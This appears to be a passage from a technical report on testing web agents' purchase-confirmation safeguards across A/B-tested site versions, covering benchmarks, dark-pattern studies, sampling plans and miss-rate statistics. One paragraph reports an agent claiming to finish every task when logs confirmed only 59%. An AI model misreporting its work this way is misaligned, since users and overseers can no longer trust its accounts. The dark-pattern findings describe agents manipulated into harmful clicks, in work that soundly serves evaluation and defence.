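The German version of *OpenApps* changes nearly every word on the screen, so a failure there doesn't show which element caused it. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a single control, such as the field for choosing a date. Its six mock sites, all in Russian, cover a marketplace, books, groceries, train tickets, hotels and personal documents. In one version of the hotel site, the agent clicks on dates in a pop-up calendar, while in another it has to type them. The instruction and the test for success stay the same.

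The sites record what the agent does. For example, when the agent selects a date, the page writes the date to a log, whichever control the agent used. The agent passes a task only if the log contains every event listed for that task. There are 65 handwritten tasks, plus 87 variants made from 25 of them. Of the variants, 70 change one control, 12 change only the colour theme, and five change three controls that share a screen.

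The authors define an agent's sensitivity to a control as

Δ(h, w) = EMS_h(D_w) − EMS_h(V_w)

where h is the harness, the software that connects a model to the browser, and w is the control. D_w is the set of original tasks that have a variant for this control, and V_w is the set of those variants. EMS, the event-match score, is the share of tasks in which the log contains every required event. If an agent passes 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the variants, its sensitivity is 20 percentage points. Leaving the other original tasks out of D_w matters because they could be easier or harder, which would distort the comparison.

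The formula can still miss a problem because it averages the results for all the alternatives to the original control. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the hotel tasks with the pop-up calendar, 95% with a calendar that is always visible, 90% with a single field for both dates, and 55% when it has to type the dates. The three alternatives also average 80%, so the formula gives a sensitivity of zero, even though typed dates cause many failures. A tester would need a separate result for each alternative to find the problem.

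*WebPageBench* publishes no results of this kind. Its leaderboard gives each of 24 combinations of a model and a harness one overall score, from a single run of all 152 tasks. The highest score is 82.2%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash with a harness called OpenManus. Agents with recent models therefore still fail some fairly simple errands, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether a changed control was responsible. The code is public, so other researchers could run the comparison.

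In the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenManus reported completing every task, but only 59% could be confirmed from the log. Testers should therefore check a site's records instead of relying on the agent's account. Some of the train tasks end in a simulated payment that appears in the log, so testers could also use the log to look for missed confirmations, as with the records in *REAL*.

However, none of the released variants changes the payment step. They change the colour theme, how the agent browses and downloads documents, and how it enters dates, searches, cities, stations and guest numbers. The grocery site, where an agent could easily order the wrong thing, has only two variants, and both change only the theme, to dark.

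### Choosing a different product

An agent may complete its task on two versions of a page but buy a different item on each. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. On each page, they changed the appearance or position of the first item in 48 ways without changing its text or function. They then counted how often four agents clicked on the item, with 50 trials for each variant.

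A coloured background raised an item's click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. Across the five sites, OpenAI's agent clicked the original item in 36.4% of trials, compared with 49.6% when the item had an orange background and 5.5% when it was in a sidebar. On the Booking page, UI-TARS chose the first hotel in 18% of trials, but never after the researchers moved it to the middle of the list. Agents also clicked larger items more often. Fonts, text colours and blurred product photos usually made little difference.

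The researchers compared up to 960 combinations of agent, page and variant, testing each for significance at the 5% level. Dozens would appear significant by chance, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the result for any one font or colour. The patterns suggest that a tester can treat most font changes as minor. Position and size need more attention when the agent has to choose a product.

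Yu and colleagues studied visual features partly because earlier work had focused on text. They describe *What is your AI agent buying?* by Allouah and colleagues (2025) as examining how price, ratings and reviews affect what agents choose in online shops. Real A/B tests often change such information too, so a variant could affect an agent's choice through its text as well as its appearance.

If a user asks for "a good laptop", the way the page presents the laptops, such as an orange background behind one of them, may partly determine which one the agent buys. A safeguard that asks the user to confirm the order can help them catch a poor choice, but only if the request names the product and the price instead of just asking "Shall I place the order?"

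### When a version leads to a harmful click

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, measured harmful clicks separately from task success. They built TrickyArena, which consists of a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. The sites contain 14 dark patterns, designs that push visitors into doing something they did not intend. For example, one in the shop adds a warranty to the cart without asking.

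The researchers can switch each pattern on or off by changing the web address. This gives them two versions of a site that differ in one element, much like the arms of an A/B test. They ran six agents three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, mostly with GPT-4o as the underlying model. On average, the agents did what the pattern was pushing for, such as buying the warranty, in 41% of runs. The results of four agents show why success and harm need separate measurements:

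| Agent | Harmful step, task finished | Harmful step, task failed | No harmful step, task finished | No harmful step, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |
| WebArena's agent | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |

BrowserUse took the harmful step in 69% of runs and Agent-E in 12%. In two thirds of its runs, Agent-E avoided the harmful step but also failed the task, so its lower rate may not mean it is safer. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs with this outcome by the three weakest agents. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or stopped before it reached the dark pattern.

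Failed runs may not explain the whole difference. Of the runs that Agent-E finished, 28% included the harmful step, compared with 77% for BrowserUse. Agent-E may have been more careful, or it may have finished mainly tasks where the dark pattern was easy to avoid.

Ersoy and colleagues also made eight variants of one dark pattern, a pop-up that offered a premium subscription. The variants changed the pop-up's code, its appearance, or both. One replaced the text on the buttons with pictures of the same text. Three agents had always failed this task without accepting the subscription, and they continued to do so. The other three finished fewer tasks, and some also accepted the subscription less often. When only the appearance changed, the agent DoBrowser stopped accepting the subscription but also stopped finishing the task. When only the code changed, BrowserUse accepted the subscription 42%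 less often and finished the task 83% less often.

The way a site presents the same offer can therefore change how often an agent takes a harmful step. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment covered only one task, with three runs per version. The agents in this experiment took fewer harmful steps mostly because they could no longer operate the page. A different redesign could increase harmful steps, for example by making a purchase button easier to find while leaving the price in small type.

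BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for a political donation when it was the only dark pattern on the news site, but clicked the "donate now" button when the researchers added three pop-ups. Although this was a single case, overlapping experiments on a real site could interact in the same way.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, adding a warning to the agent's instructions. A warning that described the particular dark pattern and how to avoid it worked better than a general one. Even with the specific warning, the agents took the harmful step in 43.0% of runs, about 32% below the rate without a warning. A developer can write a specific warning only after seeing the version of the site that contains the pattern. If a site shows a pattern to 10% of visitors and the developer has never seen it, the agent will get the general warning at best.

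All these patterns push the visitor towards a particular choice. Most A/B tests aren't designed to do that, so the 41% rate is weak evidence of how often an agent takes a harmful step on ordinary pages.

### Why task success can hide missed confirmations

A safeguard's miss rate counts only the irreversible actions that the agent takes, so it can rise on a version where the agent completes fewer tasks. Suppose a tester asks an agent to place 100 orders on each of two versions of a checkout, and a simulated user approves every request for confirmation:

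| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the tester requested | 100 | 100 |
| Orders the agent placed | 90 | 20 |
| Placed after asking the user | 81 | 12 |
| Placed without asking | 9 | 8 |
| Unconfirmed orders per request | 9% | 8% |
| Miss rate per order placed | 10% | 40% |

When an agent often fails at its task, a bad safeguard can be hard to notice. When the agent places an order on version B, it is four times as likely to do so without asking as on version A. Version B still seems slightly safer when measured by unconfirmed orders per request, because the agent completes fewer orders there. If the developer improves the agent so that it also completes 90 orders on version B, and the miss rate stays at 40%, the agent will place 36 orders without asking.

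Task scores don't show which kind of failure occurred, either. In *OpenApps*, an agent that never forwards a message gets the same score as one that forwards it to the wrong person, although only the second has done something the user can't undo. An agent that stops to ask and gets no answer also fails, as in *REAL*. Safeguard testers need to distinguish these cases, which *OpenApps* didn't need to do because it studied agents that work without human approval.

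A separate guardrail model is easier to test on its own. With the kind that Zheng and colleagues describe, a tester can present the same purchase on a review page and on a one-click page, then compare the risk labels the model assigns. This works even if the agent couldn't have reached either page by itself.

Miss rates probably vary across versions, because an agent reads the same page to find a button and to recognize that pressing it needs confirmation. If UI-TARS can't operate a dark page, it will probably also have trouble finding the subscription terms there. But task success results don't measure the size of this effect. A button that is hard to find may have a clear label, so the agent would press it less often but still ask first. An agent may also find a one-click button immediately but not realize that it charges a card.

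The effect may also depend on what the safeguard reads. A safeguard that reads the accessibility tree should be less sensitive to changes in colour and font than one that reads screenshots, because those changes usually don't affect the text. Both could fail if the site changes "Pay now" to "Continue".

### How closely generated versions resemble real ones

Some versions in *OpenApps* are deliberately difficult. Few real sites use a script font for their whole interface or display a false message that the task is complete. Such versions can reveal a weakness, but agents may fail on them much more often than they would in ordinary use.

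Ullrich and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with common designs, using three popular fonts, three popular colour palettes, and translations into French, German and Spanish. Three agents tried three to-do list tasks on each version. GPT-4o completed every task on every version when given screenshots and the accessibility tree, but none with screenshots alone. UI-TARS completed every task except with the Roboto font, where it succeeded in only a third of attempts.

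This is weaker evidence than the main experiment that versions matter, but it isn't good evidence that they don't. The tasks were too easy for one agent and too hard for another, so neither agent's results could show a difference. The Roboto result might also come from as few as three attempts. A better test would use tasks that the agent only sometimes completes, and repeat them often enough to separate the effect of the font from chance.

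The experiment on visual features seems more realistic, because it started from pages of real sites and people removed the variants that broke the layout. But it changed only one item on each page. When a shop tests a new design, it may enlarge every product or change the whole background, so no single item stands out. The agents' preference for a highlighted item might apply to a sponsored product or an "editor's choice" but not to a redesign of the whole page.

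Ersoy and colleagues decided against copying real sites such as Amazon and Yahoo because copies often lose functions such as logging in, searching and filtering. They built their own sites instead, which let them control exactly what each click does. They based the dark patterns on published collections of real examples but designed the rest of each site themselves.

A bigger problem for safeguard testing is that the generated versions mostly don't vary the things that companies vary in their own tests. Companies have experimented with prices, shipping offers, preset donation amounts and where a checkout shows a credit card offer. *OpenApps* mostly changes colours, fonts and descriptions, and *WebPageBench* changes the controls an agent uses before it pays. TrickyArena comes closer to the purchase itself because it can add a warranty to the cart.

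*OpenApps* can generate thousands of versions on an ordinary computer, which would help a tester check whether an agent can read a button in many colours and fonts. None of those versions has a checkout that lacks a review page. To see how an agent handles that, a tester would learn more from two carefully built checkouts, one with a review page and one with a button that charges a saved card.

The tester could check how realistic the two checkouts are by copying two versions that a real shop is serving and running the agent on both the copies and the originals, stopping the live runs before the last click. If the agent asks for confirmation less often on the same version in both the copies and the originals, and by a similar amount, the copies are probably realistic enough to test that difference. If the difference appears only on the copies, it probably comes from something that isn't on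 the shop's real site.

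## How can a tester obtain a fair sample of live versions?

A sample of live versions is fair if every version the agent's users see had a chance of appearing in the test, and the tester knows roughly how likely each one was to appear. The sample doesn't have to match the proportions users see, because a tester can run extra tests on a rare checkout and give each of those runs less weight afterwards. But weighting can't correct for a version that had no chance of appearing, such as a phone checkout in a test that used only desktop browsers.

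For each variant, the tester needs the share of users who see it, p(v), and the safeguard's miss rate on it, m(v). The tester can measure these separately. Ordinary customers can report which checkouts a shop serves them and how often, without an agent accessing their accounts. The tester can then measure m(v) by running the agent on those checkouts with test accounts, or on copies of the checkouts.

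### Whose purchases is the test about?

The tester should first write down which users the result will describe, for example people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States who buy from one shop through one agent. The agent matters because its design affects which page the site sends. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues compared eight browser agents in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025). ChatGPT agent used a browser on its provider's servers, while Perplexity's Comet ran on the user's computer. Claude for Chrome was an extension inside the user's existing browser. Browser Use, when run locally, opened the user's installed Chrome with a separate profile, so the user's history and passwords did not load. A shop might therefore recognize a returning customer who uses Claude for Chrome but not recognize the same person using Browser Use.

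The tester next lists the factors that could change the page: region, login, account age, saved payment method, device, language and arm. The tester can set all of these except the arm, which the site sets. Each combination of the other six is a possible stratum, a group that the tester samples and reports separately. With three regions, two devices and two languages, there are 12 strata of signed-out visitors. Signed-in visitors may also have a new or an old account, with or without a saved card, which adds 48 more.

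Few testers can cover 60 strata for one shop. A factor needs its own strata if it probably changes what a click does, or if the developer wants a separate result for it. The tester can vary the other factors at random within each stratum, in proportion to their share among users. For example, if one in ten German users browses in English, one in ten German test profiles should too.

A tester who leaves out some combinations of location and device can miss versions of a site. *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023), a study of advertising on children's websites, visited sites from five cities with a desktop browser but from only Frankfurt and New York with a mobile one. That plan suited the study, which wasn't comparing devices. A safeguard tester using the same plan would miss a checkout that a shop shows only to phones in London.

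### Fresh profiles and account panels

If a site assigns visitors to arms by cookie, fresh browser profiles are enough. If it assigns them by account, the tester needs a panel, which is a set of accounts kept for repeated use. To estimate the miss rate in a stratum, the tester should average the runs within each account and then average across accounts. Otherwise an account with many runs would count as many customers.

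The tester should open all the accounts before looking at the pages they receive, and keep any account that gets odd pages. Replacing some of the accounts now and then also helps, because old test accounts build up a record of abandoned carts and declined offers that few customers have.

When a site shows a version to few visitors, the tester can save effort by finding that version before running the agent. Suppose a shop uses cookies to assign 10% of visitors to a checkout without a review page. The tester opens the checkout in 200 fresh browser profiles, finds the short version in about 20 of them, and saves every profile with its cookies. Even if the shop's server picks the version, sending back the cookies from an earlier response keeps the visitor in the same one, according to documentation from Webtrends Optimize, a vendor of A/B testing software.

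The tester can now run the agent 100 times on each version, restoring a saved profile before every run. If the agent misses 2% of purchases on the usual checkout and 20% on the short one, the plain average of all 200 runs is 11%. Weighting by the shares from the first step gives the figure for users:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

### Running the conditions at the same time

If the German runs take place on Monday and the American runs on Thursday, a rollout on Tuesday can look like a difference between countries. Web researchers avoid this by starting the visits at the same time. In *The Blind Men and the Internet*, Jueckstock, Sarker and colleagues (2019) visited 5,000 popular domains from a university, a home connection, an Amazon data centre and the anonymity network Tor. They used three browser setups and repeated everything five times. Each browser waited until the other three were ready,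 and the four visits started within one second of each other in all but 11 of 75,000 sets.

The computers at the home connection, the slowest location, could handle only eight visits at once, which limited every other location to eight as well. Agent runs can also take many minutes, so two agents that start together may reach the checkout at very different times. The tester should therefore record the time of every page and mix the strata within each hour.

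The researchers in that study replaced the browser's random-number function with a version that always gives the same sequence, to remove differences unrelated to location. This precaution would spoil a test of variants. Some sites may use that function to create a visitor's identifier or pick an arm, so every fresh profile could land in the same arm.

### Stopping before the order reaches the shop

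A live test has to let the agent try to buy something without completing the purchase. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites. A person first completes each task and identifies the final network request, the message from browser to site that would place the order or send the application. The agent then works on the real site until it triggers a matching request, and the test software saves the request's contents and blocks it.

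Blocking the order before it reaches the shop suits a safeguard test because the agent has already made its decision by then. If the agent sends the order without asking the user, the run counts as a miss, even though the shop never receives the order. The tester also needs a simulated user to answer when the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues scored a run as failed if the agent stopped before attempting the final action, and six of their eight models had many failures at that step. In some of those runs, the agent may have stopped because a safeguard worked as intended.

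The block may not work on every variant, however. It recognizes the request that a person saw while completing the task, and a one-click checkout may send a different request to a different address. The software blocked the right request in all of the human reference runs, but that check did not cover versions that no annotator received. On an unfamiliar variant, the agent could place a real order. A careful tester would have a person find the final request for each known variant, block any unfamiliar request that carries order or payment details, and use a card with a very low limit in case an order still goes through.

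Zhang and colleagues excluded paid subscriptions and tasks that they could not stop at a single request, such as uncontrolled changes to account settings and workflows with several irreversible steps. A safeguard tester will want to test some of these excluded cases, including the delivery page where "Continue" also starts a membership. It is safer to test them on a copy of the page or on a test system that the shop provides.

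### What to record on each run

Zhang and colleagues note that sites run A/B tests and vary by region and account state, so nobody can count on reproducing a run exactly. They keep five kinds of record instead: video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages and its browser actions. For identifying variants, a tester should save:

- the stratum, the account or profile, and the versions of the agent and browser
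- the IP address that the site saw and the location it suggests
- the cookies at the start and the end of the run
- any experiment and variation identifiers that the browser can read
- the HTML and accessibility tree of each page, with a screenshot just before each click
- the network traffic, including the contents of the blocked request
- the agent's question to the user, if it asked one, and the time

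A common format for recorded web traffic is the HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which lists a browser's requests and the site's responses. Mughal, Bilal and Fatima (2026), in *Software Testing at the Network Layer*, recorded 108 HAR files by visiting two pages on each of 18 sites three times with a fresh profile. These files can contain login cookies and home addresses, so a tester should encrypt them and remove personal details before sharing them.

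Recordings sometimes fail, and not always at random. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, which compared automated visitors with people, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) found that one agent's recordings lacked the site's responses for about 85% of the first pages it visited. They excluded those pages from comparisons that required the responses. If a recorder failed mainly on one checkout design, dropping the incomplete runs would leave that design underrepresented in the sample.

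Experiment identifiers are the quickest clue when they are available. Optimizely's *Web Experimentation JavaScript API Reference* describes commands that list the active experiments in the browser and the visitor's variation in each. In 2016, Reisman released a browser extension that used this kind of access to try to highlight the parts of a page under test. However, according to Optimizely's *getActiveExperiments*, customers of a related product can mask experiment names, leaving only identifying numbers. The API reference also suggests switching the software off on pages such as checkout confirmations, so an empty list doesn't prove that no experiment is running. The list can also miss experiments that run on the shop's own server.

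### Grouping runs into variants

When the site hides the assignment, the tester has to infer it from the saved pages. Grouping pages whose lists of elements have a high Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Demir and colleagues used for trackers, can give badly wrong results on a checkout. Suppose a product page has 60 elements, and the one-click version adds a single button. The index for the two versions is 60/61, or 0.98. Two copies of the ordinary version, one with 12 extra elements of recommended products, have an index of 60/72, or 0.83. Any cut-off between the two values groups the one-click page with the ordinary page and splits the two ordinary pages.

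It is better to sort the page versions first by what the click does. The tester notes which click commits the user, the label on its button, whether the price and terms are on the screen, and which options the shop has preselected. Overall structure helps only after that, once the tester has removed product names, prices, advertisements and recommendations.

Mistakenly splitting one variant into two groups doesn't change the overall miss rate if the weights are right, but each group is small and its result noisy. Merging two variants is worse, because a 30% miss rate on some pages can go unnoticed when the rate on most pages is 1%. When in doubt, the tester should keep groups separate and merge them later.

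A tester who groups runs by page variant can check for two errors. If a saved profile loads the same checkout twice and the pages fall into different groups, the tester has probably split one variant in two, unless the site changed between loads. If two runs in one group sent final requests with different contents, such as a monthly plan in one and a yearly plan in the other when nobody chose either, the group probably contains two variants. The tester should finish the grouping before checking whether the agent asked for confirmation. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to explain each missing confirmation by inventing a variant for it.

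If the agent never reaches the checkout, the tester doesn't know which version the site would have shown. Dropping these runs would over-represent designs that the agent finds easy to use. A person can identify the version afterwards by continuing to the checkout in the same browser profile. Checking before the agent's run is risky because some sites change their offers after a visitor declines one.

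### Four places to find variants

The tester's own accounts give the most control, because the tester can repeat runs, compare agents and stop every purchase. But a panel of these accounts will include few old ones, and a site's terms may allow each person only one account, so the accounts should belong to real people who have agreed to take part. Creating dozens of fake customers could breach those terms and would also distort the shop's own experiments.

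A tester can recruit volunteers, whose accounts have real histories. The browser extension in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* had 340 test users, who shopped for things they wanted. Hannak and colleagues paid each shopper $1 to let a script search shops in the shopper's own browser for about 45 minutes. Their method kept the shoppers' cookies but sent all the traffic through Boston, which hid their real locations from the shops. An extension that records pages on the volunteer's own connection avoids hiding the location.

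Volunteers who record checkout pages with a browser extension may differ from an agent's users, and many won't finish the study. Running an experimental agent in a volunteer's real account would also be reckless. Volunteers are most useful for showing which versions of a checkout exist. The extension should save only the checkout's structure, and only after the volunteer has had a chance to inspect it.

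A deployed agent already loads the pages its users get, so its records are the most direct source for p(v), but also the most sensitive. Ukani and colleagues point out that browser agents may have access to passwords, email and financial accounts. European data protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data and limits that use to what is necessary for its purpose. A developer could have the agent reduce each checkout to a short code on the user's device, send only the code, and discard codes that come from very few users.

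Randomized response, an old survey technique, would add protection. To learn how many users get a one-click checkout, the software reports the truth half the time and otherwise answers yes or no at random. No single report then reveals what that user saw. If p is the true share and r the share of yes answers,

r = p/2 + 1/4, so p = 2r − 1/2

If 30% of the noisy reports are "yes", the true share of "yes" answers is about 10%. With 10,000 independent reports, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, three times what it would be without the added noise. Such records still cover only users who consent and shops where the agent already works well enough to reach the checkout.

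The fourth source is the site itself, which could give the tester a list of active experiments with their shares of visitors, or a way to request a particular arm. Some commercial software already supports such requests. Optimizely, for example, documents URL parameters that place a visitor in a chosen arm or treat them as part of a chosen audience. Requesting an arm turns off tracking by default, so the visits don't count in the experiment's results. A tester should use these parameters only with the site's agreement. The parameters can't select an arm that the site assigns with other software.

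*AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that depends on full cooperation from the owner of an experiment, who supplies two working versions of a site. In a trial on Amazon.com, 500 simulated shoppers used the existing list of search filters and 500 used a shorter one, alongside a test on human customers. Several of the authors worked at Amazon, so the cooperation came from inside the company. The simulated shoppers bought slightly more often with the shorter list, 414 times against 403 or 404 (the paper gives both figures). The paper reports the difference as significant, though an ordinary comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.4. The arrangement is more useful to a safeguard tester than the result, because nobody had to wait for a rare version to appear.

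Shops may have a reason to agree. Six professionals who run large A/B tests told Lu and colleagues that teams compete for user traffic and get little feedback before a launch. A report on how agents handle a new checkout would be useful to such teams.

A company's description of its own site can be wrong or incomplete. According to Northeastern University's account of the Hannak study, Expedia denied varying rental car prices between customers. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by their finding that real users got altered prices more often than the controls did.

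| Source | Most useful for | Main bias | Main cost | Legal or privacy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's own accounts | Miss rates | Short, artificial histories | Opening and maintaining accounts | Site terms on accounts and automated use |
| Volunteers | Finding variants the panel misses | People who agree to take part | Recruitment and payment | Consent, removal of personal data |
| Deployment records | Shares of users | Consenting users, sites where the agent works | Engineering and privacy review | Data protection law |
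| Site cooperation | Rare arms | What the site knows and chooses to disclose | Negotiation | Confidentiality agreements |

### Accounts without a past

The hardest bias to remove is that test accounts lack real histories. Hannak and colleagues could not build purchase histories at general retailers because they would have had to buy goods and return them. On travel sites, they could reserve hotel rooms and cars without paying in advance. They made one booking a night for a week, chose dates at least a month away, took no more than one room at any hotel, and cancelled everything afterwards. A week of bookings still gives an account much less history than years of ordinary shopping.

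The artificial accounts found differences at fewer general retailers than the real shoppers did. The shoppers' records couldn't show what caused the additional differences, because the shoppers differed from one another in too many ways at once.

*Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019) reports a finding by Iordanou and colleagues that geography and A/B tests explained more of the difference in how shops treat users than earlier browsing did. A tester can influence the first two by choosing locations and drawing more profiles. A profile's history can still matter, though, because a saved card depends on it and can make a one-click purchase possible.

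A tester can open accounts months ahead, make a few small purchases that someone actually needs, and save a card. The tester can then measure how much the panel misses. Sakib and colleagues compared automated visits with those of 26 people. Their agents found 82–87% of the tracking companies that the people encountered on the same pages, but only 48–49% of the companies the agents found also appeared in the people's visits. A tester can make the same comparison for checkouts. If 46 of 50 volunteers get a variant that the panel also received, the panel covers an estimated 92% of such customers, and the tester can copy the variants from the other four checkouts or request them from the shop.

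The volunteers should use their everyday browsers. Sakib and colleagues had participants clear their browsing data first, which made the comparison cleaner but removed much of the relevant history.

### When the page for agents is the right one

A site that recognizes an agent may send it a page no human gets. That page is the right one to test if the site also recognizes the agent in ordinary use, as it probably will if the product identifies itself to sites or works from its provider's servers. The test must then use the same identification, browser and network as the product. Otherwise it might measure the safeguard on a shop's checkout page for humans, which the agent never sees when it buys something for a user.

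If the product works inside the user's own browser and the shop treats it as that customer, the tester should test the page that human visitors see. A test from a data centre could then give a misleading result even if every run succeeds. Jueckstock and colleagues found that some third-party content on the sites they visited was consistently not served over their data-centre connection. The tester should run the released product as it normally runs, on computers and accounts that belong to consenting people. If the shop refuses these visits, the tester can ask it for access or report the stratum as untested.

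An agent may see a different page from a person because of its own actions, even if the site hasn't recognised it as an agent. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, one agent often accepted cookie banners, and more outside scripts loaded afterwards. That behaviour belongs in the test, since the product would presumably do the same for its users.

A tester should also record refusals. Sakib and colleagues found that refusal rates were similar across setups on the first page of a site but rose on later pages for browsers under standard automation software, so a successful visit to the homepage doesn't show that an agent can reach the checkout. Of 30 candidate sites that Mughal and colleagues tried, five blocked the browser and six timed out. The blocked sites included a marketplace and a real-estate site, where an agent's actions could be expensive. An agent can't make a mistaken purchase on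 a site it can't enter, but a tester who drops such sites without reporting them will describe a narrower range of sites than the product's users try to use.

### A plan for one shop

Take the invented shop again, with its review page for most customers and its one-click button for 10% of signed-in customers with a saved card. The agent has users in three regions, signed in or signed out, on desktop computers or phones. Assume that all the signed-in users have a saved card. Counts from the deployed agent give each stratum's share of purchases:

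| Region | Signed in, desktop | Signed in, phone | Signed out, desktop | Signed out, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 12% | 15% | 3% |
| Germany | 10% | 4% | 9% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

For the signed-in strata, the tester recruits 20 account holders in each region, 60 in all, and saves a card in each account. The tester does one run per account on a desktop and one on a phone. If the shop assigns arms by account, both devices should get the same arm, which makes their checkouts easy to compare. The two runs would share a cart, so they can't happen at the same time. The tester starts half of the accounts on the desktop and half on the phone, and empties the cart between runs.

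For the signed-out strata, the tester prepares 20 fresh profiles for each combination of region and device, which adds 120 runs to the 120 signed-in ones, for a total of 240. The tester starts runs in all three regions at the same time, in small batches that mix devices and login states, and requests the same product in every run. At the average costs per task that Zhang and colleagues report, 240 runs would cost about $150 with the model GLM-5 and $1,800 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recruiting the account holders would probably take more effort than running the agent.

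About six of the 60 accounts should get the one-click button. There is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of the 20 accounts in a given region gets it, so the tester shouldn't conclude that the button is absent from a region just because no account there got it. After the last run, someone opens the checkout in each account again to see whether a rollout has moved that account to another version.

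Keep the earlier miss rates of 30% with the one-click button and 1% elsewhere, in every region and on both devices. If exactly six accounts get the button, the signed-in miss rate is again 3.9%. Half of the runs were signed in, so a plain average over all 240 gives 2.45%. But signed-in customers make 67% of the purchases, and the weighted result is

0.67 × 3.9% + 0.33 × 1% ≈ 2.9%

By chance, the button might instead go to nine of the 60 accounts. The signed-in rate would then be about 5.4%, and the overall rate 3.9%. If the shop confirms or deployment records show that the arm holds 10% of eligible customers, the tester can use that share instead of the panel's 15%, which brings the overall rate back to 2.9%.

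## How many versions must be tested, and what may the result claim?

The plan for one shop left a 12% chance that none of the 20 accounts in a region would get the one-click button. A tester can calculate this chance in advance to decide how many accounts to open. The tester must decide separately how many runs to make on each version. Both numbers limit what the tester can claim afterwards.

### The chance of never meeting a variant

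Suppose a site gives a variant to a share q of its visitors, and the tester makes n independent draws. A draw is a new assignment, not another run on the same account. Each draw has a chance of 1 − q of getting some other page, so the chance of never meeting the variant is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and 20 draws, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For at least a 95% chance of meeting the variant, the tester needs

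n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

| Share of visitors, q | Draws for a 95% chance of meeting the variant |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A tester looking for a variant as rare as 0.1%, the usual starting share in Google's search experiments, would do better to ask the site's operator than to open 3,000 accounts.

These numbers apply to one variant at a time. If ten variants each reach 5% of visitors, 59 draws have only a 60% chance of finding all ten, and a 95% chance takes just over 100 draws. Seeing a variant once is also not enough to measure anything on it. To be 95% sure of getting at least ten accounts in a variant that reaches 5% of visitors, the tester needs to open about 310 accounts.

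A tester can also estimate the share of users who see variants the test missed. The tester divides the number of variants seen exactly once by the number of accounts sampled, a method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If three variants appear exactly once each across 60 accounts, roughly 3/60 of users, or 5%, get pages the tester hasn't seen.

### What a test without misses can rule out

The same equation gives a limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent runs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and using ln 0.05 ≈ −3 gives

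m ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 1% after 300 independent runs without a miss. One miss in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* presents a version for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 300 runs without a miss is about 1.5%.

The rule of three comes from medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that seeing no events does not show a treatment is harmless. It also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters in agent tests too, because if the scoring software notices only 80% of missed confirmations, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

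According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also works for subgroups. If the 300 runs cover ten variants equally, each variant has 30 runs and a bound of about 10%. A tester who reports only the overall 1% bound omits that the miss rate on any one variant could be as high as about 10%.

The usual error bar is useless here. It comes from the standard error

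√( m̂(1 − m̂) / n )

where m̂ is the observed miss rate, and it shrinks to zero when there are no misses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such intervals are too narrow in small evaluations generally. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and both stay above zero when every run succeeds.

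### Why 300 runs may count as 44

All of this assumes independent runs. Runs on the same variant have the same button, wording and layout, so if the agent misses once on a page, it is more likely to miss there again. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation

ρ = variance between variants / total variance

The correlation is 0 if every variant has the same miss rate, and 1 if the agent always misses on some variants and never on others. For the invented shop, with miss rates of 1% and 30%, it is 0.20.

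With b runs on each variant, the design effect is

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by D. For ten variants with 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.2, D = 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent ones. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore nearly 7% rather than 1%.

More runs on the same ten variants barely help, because the effective sample cannot exceed 10/0.2 = 50. Three runs on each of 100 variants would be equivalent to 214 independent runs and give a bound of 1.4%.

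The correction applies when the ten variants are a sample from a larger number, such as checkouts at ten shops used to represent hundreds. It isn't needed if a shop has only ten variants and the tester has covered them all. In that case, if the variants are shown equally often and each has 30 clean runs, the 1% bound on the average is valid, although the bound for each variant is still 10%.

Research on AI evaluation has found large effects of this kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors that allow for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, a design effect of about 9.3. On another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the simple one. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of groups alongside the number of questions. *evalci* (2026),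 which describes a software library for these calculations, finds that most published evaluations still have no error bar.

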